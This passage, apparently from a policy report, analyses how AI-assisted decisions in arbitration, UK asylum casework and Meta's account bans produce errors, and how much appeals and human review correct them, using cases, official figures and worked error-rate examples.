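Jeanniot gave a different account to *Global Arbitration Review*, which Mayer Brown quotes. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for more authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He added that he had trusted the service and had not checked the references.

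If that is true, the AI decided nothing, and the court inferred delegation from a failure to check. The result also had better support than the award gave it, because the Court of Appeal really had ruled on the 120-day clause. Sheehan thought a party could reasonably believe that closer research would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Closer research might equally have led him to the genuine case and the same conclusion. Osman won a new hearing because the citations were false, but it may lose again.

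### Which errors survive

If an arbitrator did the reverse of what Jeanniot describes, letting a model decide the case and then checking every citation, a court would find very little evidence of it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as a hallucination. Better tools make this question more pressing because they invent fewer cases and their remaining errors look more like ordinary legal judgement.

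| Error in the award | How the losing party could find it | What probably happens |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetical slip | Redo the sum | The arbitrator corrects it on request |
| Invented authority central to the reasoning | Look it up | Annulled in Quebec; open to challenge in England; David Horton doubts it is enough in the US |
| Real authority, misread | Read the case closely | The award stands, unless an appeal on a point of law is available |
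| Exhibit overlooked or misunderstood | Compare the award with the file | The award usually stands |

The last two rows are more troubling when setting a reliability requirement, because the losing party may fully prove the mistake and still find that nobody has the power to correct it. Checking only that citations exist does not remove these errors, just the ones a court might have caught.

*LaPaglia v. Valve*, the early American challenge mentioned above, did not reach this issue. The claimant accused an AAA arbitrator of combining claims without consent and of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 because it raised no federal question and involved less than the $75,000 needed for a dispute between citizens of different states, according to Bloomberg Government. A claimant in that position can try a state court. But the $75,000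 threshold, which is unrelated to how the arbitrator used AI, keeps many small claims out of federal court, and the AAA began using AI with small claims decided on paper.

The California bill would bar arbitrators from delegating "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI, according to CalMatters' summary. It would also bar them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties, which would cover what Jeanniot says he did. According to GovBuddy's *SB 574*, arbitrators would have to take full responsibility for their awards whether or not AI assisted.

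The ban on delegation would fit awkwardly with a process in which the parties consent to a preliminary decision by AI. Commenting on an earlier version of the bill, Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that it would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California. The AAA can answer that its human arbitrator makes the only decision that counts. Horton thinks a categorical ban could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, so such a state law might not survive. Even if it did, the losing party would have to find out that the arbitrator had delegated something.

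### How language models decide legal disputes

Tests of language models on legal disputes give some idea of what an arbitrator's AI-assisted draft might contain. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme used 500 hard questions from real court cases. Each gave the facts, the two parties' competing arguments and the question of who should win. They put each question to the same model repeatedly, on the setting meant to make its answers as predictable as possible, and the models still sometimes changed the winner. Claude 3.5 did so on roughly a tenth of the questions, GPT-4o on far more, and Gemini 1.5 on close to half.

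Testing whether a model gives the same answer each time is useful in arbitration because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If a model finds for the claimant in 14 runs out of 20 and for the respondent in 6, at least 6 runs are wrong, whichever party should have won. If the question has no right answer, the outcome depends on luck, which the parties might dislike just as much. An arbitrator who sees only one draft cannot tell whether another run would have favored the other party. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times.

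Rewording a question causes a similar problem. *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), by Purushothama and colleagues, found that changing the format of a question about what legal language means could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' answers also matched people's judgements only weakly to moderately. In an adversarial case the parties supply the wording, so a model with this weakness would favour whoever phrased the claim more effectively.

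In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and prompts urging it to behave more like the judges made little difference.

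Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a road accident case in which the main question was which state's law applied. About half of the 61 federal judges reached the answer the law required, while GPT-5 reached it every time.

That is a striking result for a single problem, and a good reason not to apply the instability figures for 2024 models to a tool in use now. It also favours the AI in the kind of dispute the AAA chose, where the documents are fairly standard and sympathy should count for little. But the experiments gave the models a short, settled statement of facts. In a construction case, much of the difficulty is working out what happened on site from invoices, photographs and emails, and a model that applies the law correctly to the wrong facts will still produce the wrong award. An institution could test for this by running its own tool several times on the same complete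 files, with each side's submissions reworded, and publishing how often the winner changed.

### What consent justifies

The usual defence of finality in arbitration is that the parties chose it. Two building firms with a $50,000 dispute may sensibly prefer a quick decision that is occasionally wrong to a slower, more expensive one. They can read the rules and take advice before deciding whether to agree. A third party has little reason to insist on a stricter error limit than the firms want.

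This argument is strongest when mistakes are equally likely to hurt either side. Suppose an arbitrator decides 100 such disputes, each all or nothing, and gets 10 wrong. If 5 of the mistakes favour claimants and 5 favour respondents, the amounts cancel out, and a firm that is sometimes a claimant and sometimes a respondent neither gains nor loses on average. If 8 of the 10 favour respondents, the overall error rate is still 10%, but a net $300,000 moves from claimants to respondents, or $3,000 per dispute.

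A building firm can expect to be on both sides of that bias over the years, but a consumer in arbitration is usually the claimant against a company. Even a small bias towards respondents therefore steadily moves money from customers to companies. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment cases eventually, and that workers' lawyers already consider employment arbitration tilted towards employers.

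Consent is also weaker there. Customers typically accept an arbitration clause in standard terms, long before any dispute and without a chance to negotiate. A respondent can decline the AI process when a case begins, but Quinn Emanuel notes that parties may also agree to it in advance, and a company could put that agreement in its standard terms. The company would also know more about the tool than the customer. The AAA sells a Resolution Simulator, built on the same technology, which predicts an outcome from one party's submission. A company with thousands of similar disputes could use it to learn which arguments succeed, while a customer with one dispute has little reason to pay for it.

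Agreeing to the use of AI may make an award harder to challenge. Osman won in Quebec because the parties had chosen a human decision-maker and the court found that they had not received that person's decision. Parties who have accepted an AI preliminary decision would find that argument much harder to make. They would still be entitled to the human review that the rules provide for, but would have to show that it did not happen. It therefore seems wrong to lower the standard of accuracy because they consented, when nobody has told them how accurate the tool is.

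For commercial parties with similar bargaining power, published evidence that the tool is at least as accurate as human arbitrators should be enough. The standard should be higher for consumers, who could often have gone to court without an arbitration clause. For them, the tool's error rate should be compared with the rate that remains in court decisions after appeals. That may lower the permitted error rate only slightly, because few people appeal over small sums. Setting separate limits for mistakes against each side would make a larger difference, because a tool can have a low overall error rate and still be biased against consumers.

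The company could also make the award binding only if the customer accepts it, as with decisions of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service. The AAA's rules already let both parties agree to a non-binding award. Letting only the customer reject the award would take a further change, but the customer could then go to court over a wrongful denial, the error an appeal would most often have corrected.

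## Asylum: AI summaries and changing rights of appeal

Asylum tribunals overturn a large share of the refusals that reach them, so people refused asylum would lose far more if appeals ended than parties to an arbitration, who never had an appeal. The UK's use of AI in asylum decisions is well documented. Home Office caseworkers have two AI tools, and most people they refuse can still appeal, so a tribunal can usually correct a mistake that began with either tool. But Parliament is considering a bill that would replace the tribunal, and some claimants already have no appeal.

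### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary for the caseworker who decides the claim. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions about a country by finding and summarising the Home Office's notes on conditions there.

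| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Caseworkers logged these times themselves. The 23-minute saving was a 32% reduction, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

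The Home Office also scored a sample of decisions from each group. Similar proportions met its standard, and it concluded that the tools had neither improved nor harmed decision quality. For the summary tool, that conclusion does not cover the effect of bad summaries, because technical specialists, who check the quality of casework, read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary.

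The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a full human check. It can't show what happens when a caseworker relies on a summary that omits, say, an arrest, because the specialists had removed the faulty summaries they recognised. If one faulty summary in five led to a wrong decision, 90 faulty summaries in 1,000 claims would add 18 wrong decisions, and a pilot run this way would record none of them.

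The other reassurances are weaker. The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing caseworkers, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decision. But caseworkers could not report the effect of a missing fact they never learned about. The evaluation also found that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which is probably six of the only 26 people who answered its survey. The Home Office called the pilots small and recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

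### Live use since April 2026

All asylum caseworkers have had the policy search tool since July 2025. Norris (2026), then the minister for border security and asylum, said in a parliamentary answer, *Asylum*, that the summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026. Both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

Most of what is publicly known about live use comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. It draws on written parliamentary answers, six replies to freedom-of-information requests, and letters from the minister Alex Norris in June and his successor, Anna Turley, in August.

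*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the results of checks by Home Office specialists, given in one of the freedom-of-information replies. Of the 203 summaries they examined, 139 passed, 45 (22%) failed, and 19 neither passed nor failed. Summaries that failed or raised a query went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed, or about 15% of the original 203.

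The Open Rights Group points out that both rates are well above the pilot's 9%. But the Home Office changed the test after the pilot, so the higher rates do not show that the tool got worse. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In live use, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail on relevance alone. Under the pilot's definition, the live failure rate might have been even higher.

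This is a serious gap because omissions are harder to spot than inventions, such as the false job duties in Kémy Adé's case. If a summary leaves out a claimant's account of a second arrest, the letter the claimant receives won't mention it either, and the claimant may assume that the caseworker considered the arrest and thought it unimportant.

The Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of summaries. This assumes about 70,000 summaries between April and July, based on the 17,515 cases the Home Office handles in an average month. The true number may be much lower. AIDA's *Overview of statistical practice*, part of a database on European asylum systems, counts 135,151 initial decisions in 2025, or about 11,000 a month. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the group also found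 monthly decisions had fallen by about 42% since April compared with a year earlier. Together, these figures suggest roughly 26,000 decisions in four months, and a checking rate nearer 0.8%.

On either estimate, more than 99 in 100 summaries reached caseworkers without the check that every summary had in the pilot. If the 15% failure rate held for the rest, between about 4,000 and 10,000 unfit summaries went into use. That rate is imprecise because it comes from a sample of only 203, which may not be representative. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

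The policy search tool now gets less checking than the summaries. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August Turley had confirmed the testing had ended. A wrong answer from the tool about whether a country's police protect a particular minority could recur in every claim that raises the question, whereas a mistake in a summary harms one claimant. The tool's design offers some protection, because caseworkers are supposed to open the full country note rather than rely on the answer alone.

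Claimants have little chance to catch either kind of mistake. They can correct the record of their interview, but they do not see the summary, and Turley wrote that they "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. By contrast, parties using the American Arbitration Association's tool can correct its summaries. (A later section considers when decision-makers should disclose such material.)

### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

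The Home Office responds that trained caseworkers decide every claim. A spokesperson told WIRED that caseworkers can't use the tools in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that routine quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted.

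If caseworkers follow this rule, a bad summary should do little harm. Illingworth doubts that they do, because the advertised saving is in time spent on the transcript. In his view, the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read its summary instead of the record. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's account of a legal opinion that the Open Rights Group commissioned, caseworkers who rely on summaries without reading the underlying evidence run "a significant risk" of overlooking something relevant.

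A more innocent explanation for the saving is that many caseworkers in the pilot would have known the case already and may have needed only a reminder of what was said. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. In a 2025 survey by the borders inspectorate, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who conducts the interview also makes the decision.

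That defence weakens as time passes or the case changes hands. The Open Rights Group found that the average gap between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Staff turnover was also high before the rollout. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, typically after about 11 months in the role. A caseworker who inherits a file cannot check the summary against their own memory of the interview. In the pilot version, the summary did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, so checking a single sentence could mean searching 50 pages. Johari (2026) describes the result as a reconstruction of the claimant's account that does not show the caseworker where it departs from the original.

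The routine quality check examines the decision, not the summary. A reviewer can confirm that a caseworker listed the transcript among the documents considered, but cannot tell how closely the caseworker read it. The Home Office could test this by recording how long caseworkers keep the transcript open, or by asking them about facts that appear in the transcript but not in the summary.

### How good the decisions were already

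The faults of the summaries have to be weighed against the quality of decisions caseworkers made without them. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, gives the scores that Home Office reviewers awarded to 3,040 sampled decisions in the year to October 2025. Caseworkers made these decisions before the national rollout of the summary tool, although some already had policy search.

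| Share of decisions | Tuckett's category | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | Satisfactory | Minor errors at most |
| 23% | Unsatisfactory but outcome correct | At least one significant error |
| 18% | Unsatisfactory but outcome correct | At least one "fail" error, with the outcome "probably correct" |
| 6% | Unsatisfactory and wrong | At least one "fail" error, with the outcome "probably wrong" or a breach of a special policy such as safeguarding |

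The Home Office aims for 75% of decisions to be satisfactory. Its own analysis found that 62% were satisfactory in the same year, which the inspectors could not reconcile with their figure of 54%. When senior caseworkers checked a separate sample of 258 decisions to test the technical specialists' work, they rated only 38% satisfactory. This matters for the AI pilot because technical specialists also decided which summaries were good enough for it.

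Many of the faults began at the interview. The Home Office had set a standard length of two hours, and more than three-quarters of caseworkers told the inspectors that this was too short to be thorough. In the files, inspectors found that caseworkers had asked claimants to keep their answers short and had failed to explore important facts. Even a perfect summary of such an interview will lack those facts.

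If tired or inexperienced caseworkers already overlook facts in long transcripts, that is one argument for using AI, because a good summary might draw their attention to some of those facts. The pilot found no such improvement, but it was small. These oversights are also a bad reason to relax the checks on the tool, because staff who struggle to assess a full transcript are unlikely to be good at noticing what a summary has left out.

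Of 252 caseworkers in the inspectorate's survey, 38 said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones in interviews or decisions. Inspectors found evidence that caseworkers had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, though managers said they had dealt with these incidents. Testing the approved tools would not reveal errors introduced by unapproved ones.

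### Why so many appeals succeed

The tribunal allowed 39.5% of the asylum appeals it decided in 2025, according to AIDA, which uses Ministry of Justice figures. Home Office reviewers rated only 6% of decisions as wrong. Much of the gap exists because the two figures measure different things.

The 6% is a share of all decisions, while only refusals go to appeal. Refusals made up 59% of initial decisions in 2025. If every wrong decision had been a refusal, about 10% of refusals would have been wrong.

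Most refused people seem to appeal, so it seems unlikely that the rest arises because only people with strong cases do. In the year to September 2025, the Home Office refused 75,354 people and the tribunal received 57,184 asylum appeals, according to Free Movement, a website on immigration law. That is about three appeals for every four people refused, although the comparison is rough because some appeals concern earlier refusals. If three-quarters of refused people appealed and 39.5% of them won, the tribunal would overturn about 30% of all refusals, three times the 10% that reviewers would call wrong. The true share is lower if many appeals end without a ruling.

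A better comparison follows the same claims from the first decision to the latest. The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* does this for claims made between 2007 and 2022. For each year of claim, the grant rate after appeals and reconsiderations was between 8 and 29 percentage points higher than the initial rate. Like the 6%, these differences are shares of all decided claims, and even the smallest is larger than 6%. The years differ, but who appeals clearly doesn't explain the whole gap.

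The way reviewers score decisions explains some of it. The Home Office defines a "fail" error as one that means the outcome "cannot necessarily be relied upon", but a decision with such an error still counts as having a correct outcome if the reviewer thinks the outcome was probably right. Adding the 18% in that group to the 6% gives 24% of decisions with at least one error serious enough to put the outcome in doubt. The 6% includes decisions that breached a policy such as safeguarding, so it doesn't only count wrong outcomes. The Home Office has proposed describing the middle two groups in the table as "correct decisions with errors", which would make the doubt harder to see.

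The tribunal also has more evidence than a reviewer, who reads the caseworker's reasoning and the existing file. A judge can hear the claimant give evidence, and considers the situation at the date of the hearing, often more than a year after the refusal. By then the claimant may have a medical report on their scars, or the government they fled may have changed. Some refusals that the tribunal overturns were therefore reasonable on the file but wrong on the facts, like some of the benefit denials in *Mathews*. The tribunal will also wrongly allow some appeals.

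The Home Office's score cannot serve as the error rate in the earlier formula, because subtracting reversals of 30% from an error rate of 10% gives a negative number. Suppose that 40 of every 100 refusals are wrong on the facts and the tribunal corrects 30 of them. The correction rate is then 0.75, and without an appeal the Home Office would have to cut wrongful refusals from 40 in 100 to 10. If only 35 were wrong and the tribunal still corrected 30, the Home Office would have to cut them to 5. These error rates are invented, but they show why losing the appeal would raise the required accuracy much more in asylum than in arbitration.

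The Home Office learns little from these corrections. Tuckett found that it got no regular feedback from tribunal hearings on the quality of its original decisions. A change of computer system had left the department unable to send appeal results back to the units that made those decisions, and it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. A separate unit reviews a limited number of refusals before the hearing. Of those it withdrew in 2024, 74% were incorrect or partly flawed. If an AI summary caused a run of bad refusals, a tribunal might overturn each one without anyone tracing the cause.

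### The bill to replace the tribunal

A merits appeal can correct a bad summary even if nobody knows that AI produced it, because the judge works from the interview record and the claimant's evidence and doesn't need the caseworker's summary. How well this continues to work depends on who hears the appeal.

The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which was not law as of early December 2026, would transfer these appeals from the First-tier Tribunal to a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. The House of Commons sent the bill to the Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). The House of Lords' *Order Paper for 6 January 2027* lists its second reading, the first full debate there, for that day.

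The government mainly argues that appeals take too long. The tribunal had a backlog of 151,767 cases in March 2026, and appeals took 61 weeks on average, according to a minister's statement in Westminster Brief's *Immigration and Asylum*. Waiting more than a year for a correction harms a wrongly refused person even if they eventually win, so faster appeals would be an improvement.

The new authority would expand its capacity partly by recruiting people who are not lawyers. Under the text published by UK Parliament, only senior adjudicators would need legal experience, normally at least two years in practice. The Oxford law lecturer Bell, in *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (Part 1)*, expects executive adjudicators, who would need no such experience, to hear most cases. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, replies that magistrates and parole board members make serious decisions without law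 degrees. Bell's objection is more practical, that asylum law is complex and changes often, many claimants have no lawyer, and the government wants the new system ready by late 2027. Poor training could move the backlog to the Upper Tribunal, which would hear further appeals on points of law.

Bell is also concerned about the authority's independence. The Home Secretary would appoint its first four senior officials, and the Home Office could attach conditions to its funding. The bill forbids ministers from using special access to influence particular decisions, but pressure to meet a target for clearing cases could still lead the authority to spend less time on each case, even if no minister intervened in any of them.

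The reform would keep the appeal but change the accuracy required of AI. If three-quarters of wrongly refused people appeal and the present tribunal corrects nine in ten of their cases, 32 or 33 of every 100 wrongful refusals remain uncorrected. If the new adjudicators correct only eight in ten, 40 remain. To stop the total from rising, the Home Office would have to make about 19% fewer wrongful refusals. If quicker hearings persuaded more wrongly refused people to appeal or to see their case through, the required accuracy could fall.

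The new body's mistakes might also be harder to correct. People could challenge most of its decisions only by asking it to review them or by appealing to the Upper Tribunal, and an adjudicator who misjudged whether a claimant was telling the truth may have made no error of law. Opposition MPs proposed removing the Upper Tribunal appeal, according to UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)* (2026). The version of the bill that reached the Lords keeps that appeal.

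### Claims with no appeal

Some asylum refusals in the UK already have no merits appeal, because the Home Office certifies the claim as clearly unfounded. The Open Rights Group says the AI tools are used "in every asylum decision", and the Home Office gave them to all asylum caseworkers. Taken literally, that includes certified claims, but neither statement mentions certification, so this is an inference from how widely the tools were rolled out. The Home Office could settle the question by publishing how many certified refusals followed an AI summary.

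If caseworkers do use the tools for these claims, a single omission could lead to a refusal and also remove the right to appeal against it. A claim is clearly unfounded only if it is bound to fail, so one credible fact can be enough to make it arguable. Suppose a claimant mentions on page 38 of a transcript that the police came back for her brother, and the summary leaves this out. The claim now looks hopeless, so the caseworker refuses it and certifies it as clearly unfounded. She then loses the appeal in which a judge would have read that page.

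The summary may therefore have made a certified claim look weak, so the apparent weakness of these claims doesn't show that errors in them are rare. The formula in the second section treats the error rate and the correction rate as separate, but here the same mistake raises the error rate and reduces the correction rate to zero. Judicial review remains available, and failing to consider relevant evidence can be a ground for it, but the claimant would first have to discover that the summary left out the fact, and would probably have very little time to do so.

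Appeals can be limited in two other ways, both seen in the United States. Immigration judges there decide whether to remove people from the country, and the losing side can ordinarily appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is part of the same government department. Under a rule issued in February 2026, people could still file an appeal, but the Board would not have to consider it. In March, a court ruled against key parts of the rule.

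Discretionary review can make appeals look more effective than they are. Suppose that 80 of 100 wrongly refused people appeal and the Board would correct three-quarters of the cases it considers. It corrects 60 if it has to consider all 80, but only 15 if it accepts 20. The correction rate then falls from 0.6 to 0.15, although just as many people have appealed. The Board might do better by choosing the strongest cases, but if it chose them mainly by reading the judge's decision, it would probably miss cases where an important fact is missing from the decision.

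Fast-track removal, called expedited removal in US law, offers much less review. An immigration officer can order a person removed without a hearing before a judge. Someone who says they fear returning gets an interview with an asylum officer, who decides whether there is a significant possibility that they could qualify for asylum. If the officer decides there is not, an immigration judge can review that finding, normally within seven days, but the person cannot then appeal to the Board. Federal courts can consider only a few narrow questions, such as whether the person is a US citizen or already has refugee status. The Supreme Court upheld those limits in 2020 in the case of a man arrested shortly after crossing the border.

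The judge in this process reconsiders the merits, so some errors are corrected, but the review is quick and the claimant has had only days to prepare. An AI summary of the officer's interview would be much riskier here than in an ordinary UK claim, because the judge might start from the same summary and nobody could reconsider the facts afterwards.

### Return to danger

A correction also has to come in time, because a ruling after removal can't undo harm the person has already suffered. For asylum, the formula therefore needs another term, *s*, for the share of corrections that arrive before removal:

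wrongful refusals not corrected in time = *e*(1 − *acs*)

Suppose the appeal body would correct 60 of 100 wrongful refusals, but 12 of those corrections come after the person has left. Then 48 people receive an effective correction and 52 do not. In an ordinary UK appeal, the claimant can stay until the tribunal rules, so *s* is close to 1. If people can appeal only from abroad, *s* is zero for anyone whose danger begins on arrival, however fair the hearing.

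Removal also makes wrong refusals harder to detect. The Home Office will often be unable to find someone it has returned, and the people who suffer most may be the least able to report it. By contrast, an agency that wrongly stops a disability payment can write to the person a year later, reopen the file and count the error. Finding few mistakes after removal is therefore very weak evidence that few occurred. To measure the error rate, reviewers have to re-decide a sample of refusals while the claimants are still in the country and can answer questions.

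When a refusal cannot be appealed, someone other than the caseworker should at least check the summary against the full transcript before anyone relies on it, as the Home Office did in its own pilot. A thorough check would probably use up the time saved, because the summary saved 23 minutes and caseworkers without one spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript. In these cases it may be simpler for the caseworker to read the transcript without a summary.

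## Account bans: automated enforcement by platforms

A platform that has kept a wrongly banned user's data can restore almost everything, whereas nobody can undo what happens to an asylum seeker returned to danger. The difficulty is identifying which bans were wrong. Most of the public evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

### How Meta bans an account

Meta bans some users for repeated violations and others for a single serious one. When it removes a post that breaks its rules, it may also add a strike to the user's account. Strikes expire after a year. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the penalties on Facebook, from a warning for the first strike to a one-day block on posting for the seventh and a 30-day block from the tenth onward. Users who keep collecting strikes lose their accounts. Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025) gives a different scale, on which a 30-day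 block or a ban can follow five strikes, so even users who read both pages can't tell how close they are to losing an account.

Instagram counts strikes too, but Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which users with 1,000 followers or fewer can't do anyway. For those users, the penalties can go from warnings straight to a ban.

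Meta can ban an account immediately for a serious violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. It may also act on indirect signals, including liking or saving such material or belonging to a group that Meta has removed, so a person can lose an account without having posted anything.

A ban on one account can also extend to linked accounts. In 2025 Meta removed 135,000 Instagram accounts for sexualised comments or requests aimed at accounts featuring young children, and another 500,000 accounts linked to them, according to Neowin's *Meta removes 635,000 Instagram and Facebook accounts posing threat to child safety*. This makes sense against abusers who keep spare accounts, but it also means one mistake can remove several of an innocent user's accounts. Knowles (2026), in *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*, describes Natalie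 Martinez, a mother near Chicago who first lost an account promoting her son's soccer team, then her own Facebook page and several other Instagram accounts. She won them back on appeal within three days, lost access again, and had to appeal a second time.

People still make some of these decisions, but their share is falling. In February 2026, a human reviewer judged that an Instagram profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders broke Meta's rules, and Meta disabled the account (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026). By June, large language models were doing roughly half of the reviews that people used to do, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026).

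Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks that stay with its expert teams. Meta said this in March, the month Camille Hanson's ordeal began, and her appeal ended with an automated refusal. In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto appealed against the loss of her accounts and learned within minutes that her case was closed and she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post drawing on Canadian news reports. Such a quick refusal leaves very little time to read through a 20-year-old account, though it doesn't prove that no person looked.

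### Wrongful bans for child sexual exploitation

More than 500 users contacted the BBC in 2025 to complain about bans, many of them over accusations of child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that Instagram banned Ryan, a former teacher in London, in May. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and upheld the ban. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and told him, "We're sorry we've got this wrong". Instagram banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him.

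Meta has admitted other mistakes one at a time. TechRound reports that when the US broadcaster ABC7 asked about the accounts of a business owner and a young man accused at 19, a spokesperson said Meta had removed them in error. Michael Calabro, a Chicago photographer, appealed without success from October 2025. He got his accounts back in late January, after a television station had been asking about them since November. In June 2025, Meta acknowledged that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. According to Arise News, a parliamentary committee chair in South Korea said Meta had accepted that wrongful suspensions were possible there.

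Some of these mistakes may have little to do with how well software recognises abuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted such material, the software could have classified it correctly and still banned the wrong person. Checking who controlled the account might prevent that mistake, but a more accurate image classifier would not.

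Nobody outside Meta knows how many people it has wrongly banned. More than 60,000 people had signed a petition about the bans by July 2026, but some of them may have deserved their bans, some may never have lost an account, and many people who lost one will not have signed. The cases journalists raised don't show the error rate either, because journalists tend to choose users with a convincing story.

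Meta's own error figures cover content, so they don't measure how many banned users were innocent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and adds that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives late in 2025. The 0.1% is a share of hundreds of billions of items, nearly all of which Meta left alone. Based on the figures in Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, roughly one in ten removals in the same quarter was wrong, or about 53 million across the two platforms. The error rate for bans could be lower if Meta takes more care over them, or higher if it bans people on weak signals such as a like.

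### Why most flagged users can be innocent

A detector that is right about nearly everyone can still be wrong about most of the people it accuses, if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an offender. The detector catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. On a platform with 10 million accounts, it would produce these results:

| | Offenders | Others | All accounts |
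|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,899 flagged accounts, or about 8%, belong to offenders. A platform that banned every flagged account with no human check would ban about 11 innocent people for each offender, even though its detector was 99.9% accurate.

Appeals would have to restore 91% of the wrongly banned accounts, and none of the others, to keep innocent people from outnumbering guilty ones among those still banned. Without appeals, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 11,000 innocent accounts to meet the same standard. For 99 in 100 bans to be right, the limit would be about 1 in 1.1 million.

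These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on which accounts the platform checks. If it checked only accounts that other users had reported, and 1 in 100 of those belonged to an offender, the same detector would be correct for 90% of the accounts it flagged. In a test sample where half the accounts were abusive, that figure would be 99.9%. An operator therefore has to measure the share of wrongful bans among the accounts that the live system flags.

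A human check before the ban helps a great deal but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose reviewers looked at all 10,899 flagged accounts, confirmed 90% of the offenders and cleared 95% of the innocent users. The platform would ban 810 offenders and about 500 innocent people, so 62% of bans would be right, compared with 8% without review. (Reviewers can also confirm a mistake, as Ryan's case shows, which a later section discusses.) Reviewers would also clear 90 offenders. In child abuse cases that is a serious harm, and a reason to restrict flagged accounts in some way while gathering more evidence.

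A second automated check can also help if it differs from the first. In October 2026 an automated security system suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an anti-Trump protest coalition, because an AI tool connected with the account was reading profiles and posts at about four times the normal rate. An automated review found the mistake about an hour later, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). The review may have caught the mistake because the first system had looked only for bot-like traffic.

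### The Oversight Board's first ban case

The Oversight Board decided its first case on a permanent ban in June 2026, after Meta referred it as a pilot. The banned account had more than 70,000 followers and had shown a journalist's face under a bullseye. The Board upheld the ban, finding that the threats were credible and that a lesser penalty would not have protected the journalist.

The Board also found that Meta had acted too slowly. The journalist's contacts at Meta had to escalate the matter twice. The first time, Meta removed only a post that called her a whore. The second time, it identified the threats and banned the account. The Board wrote that the delay had exposed her to "intolerable risk for a prolonged period" and that someone without her connections would have had no recourse.

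An error limit that covered only wrongful bans would not count this case as an error, because Meta banned the right person. For threats of violence, the separate limit on missed violations should also account for how long removal takes. If a platform removes 95 of 100 credible threats, but 40 of those only after a month, only 55 of the people threatened got timely protection.

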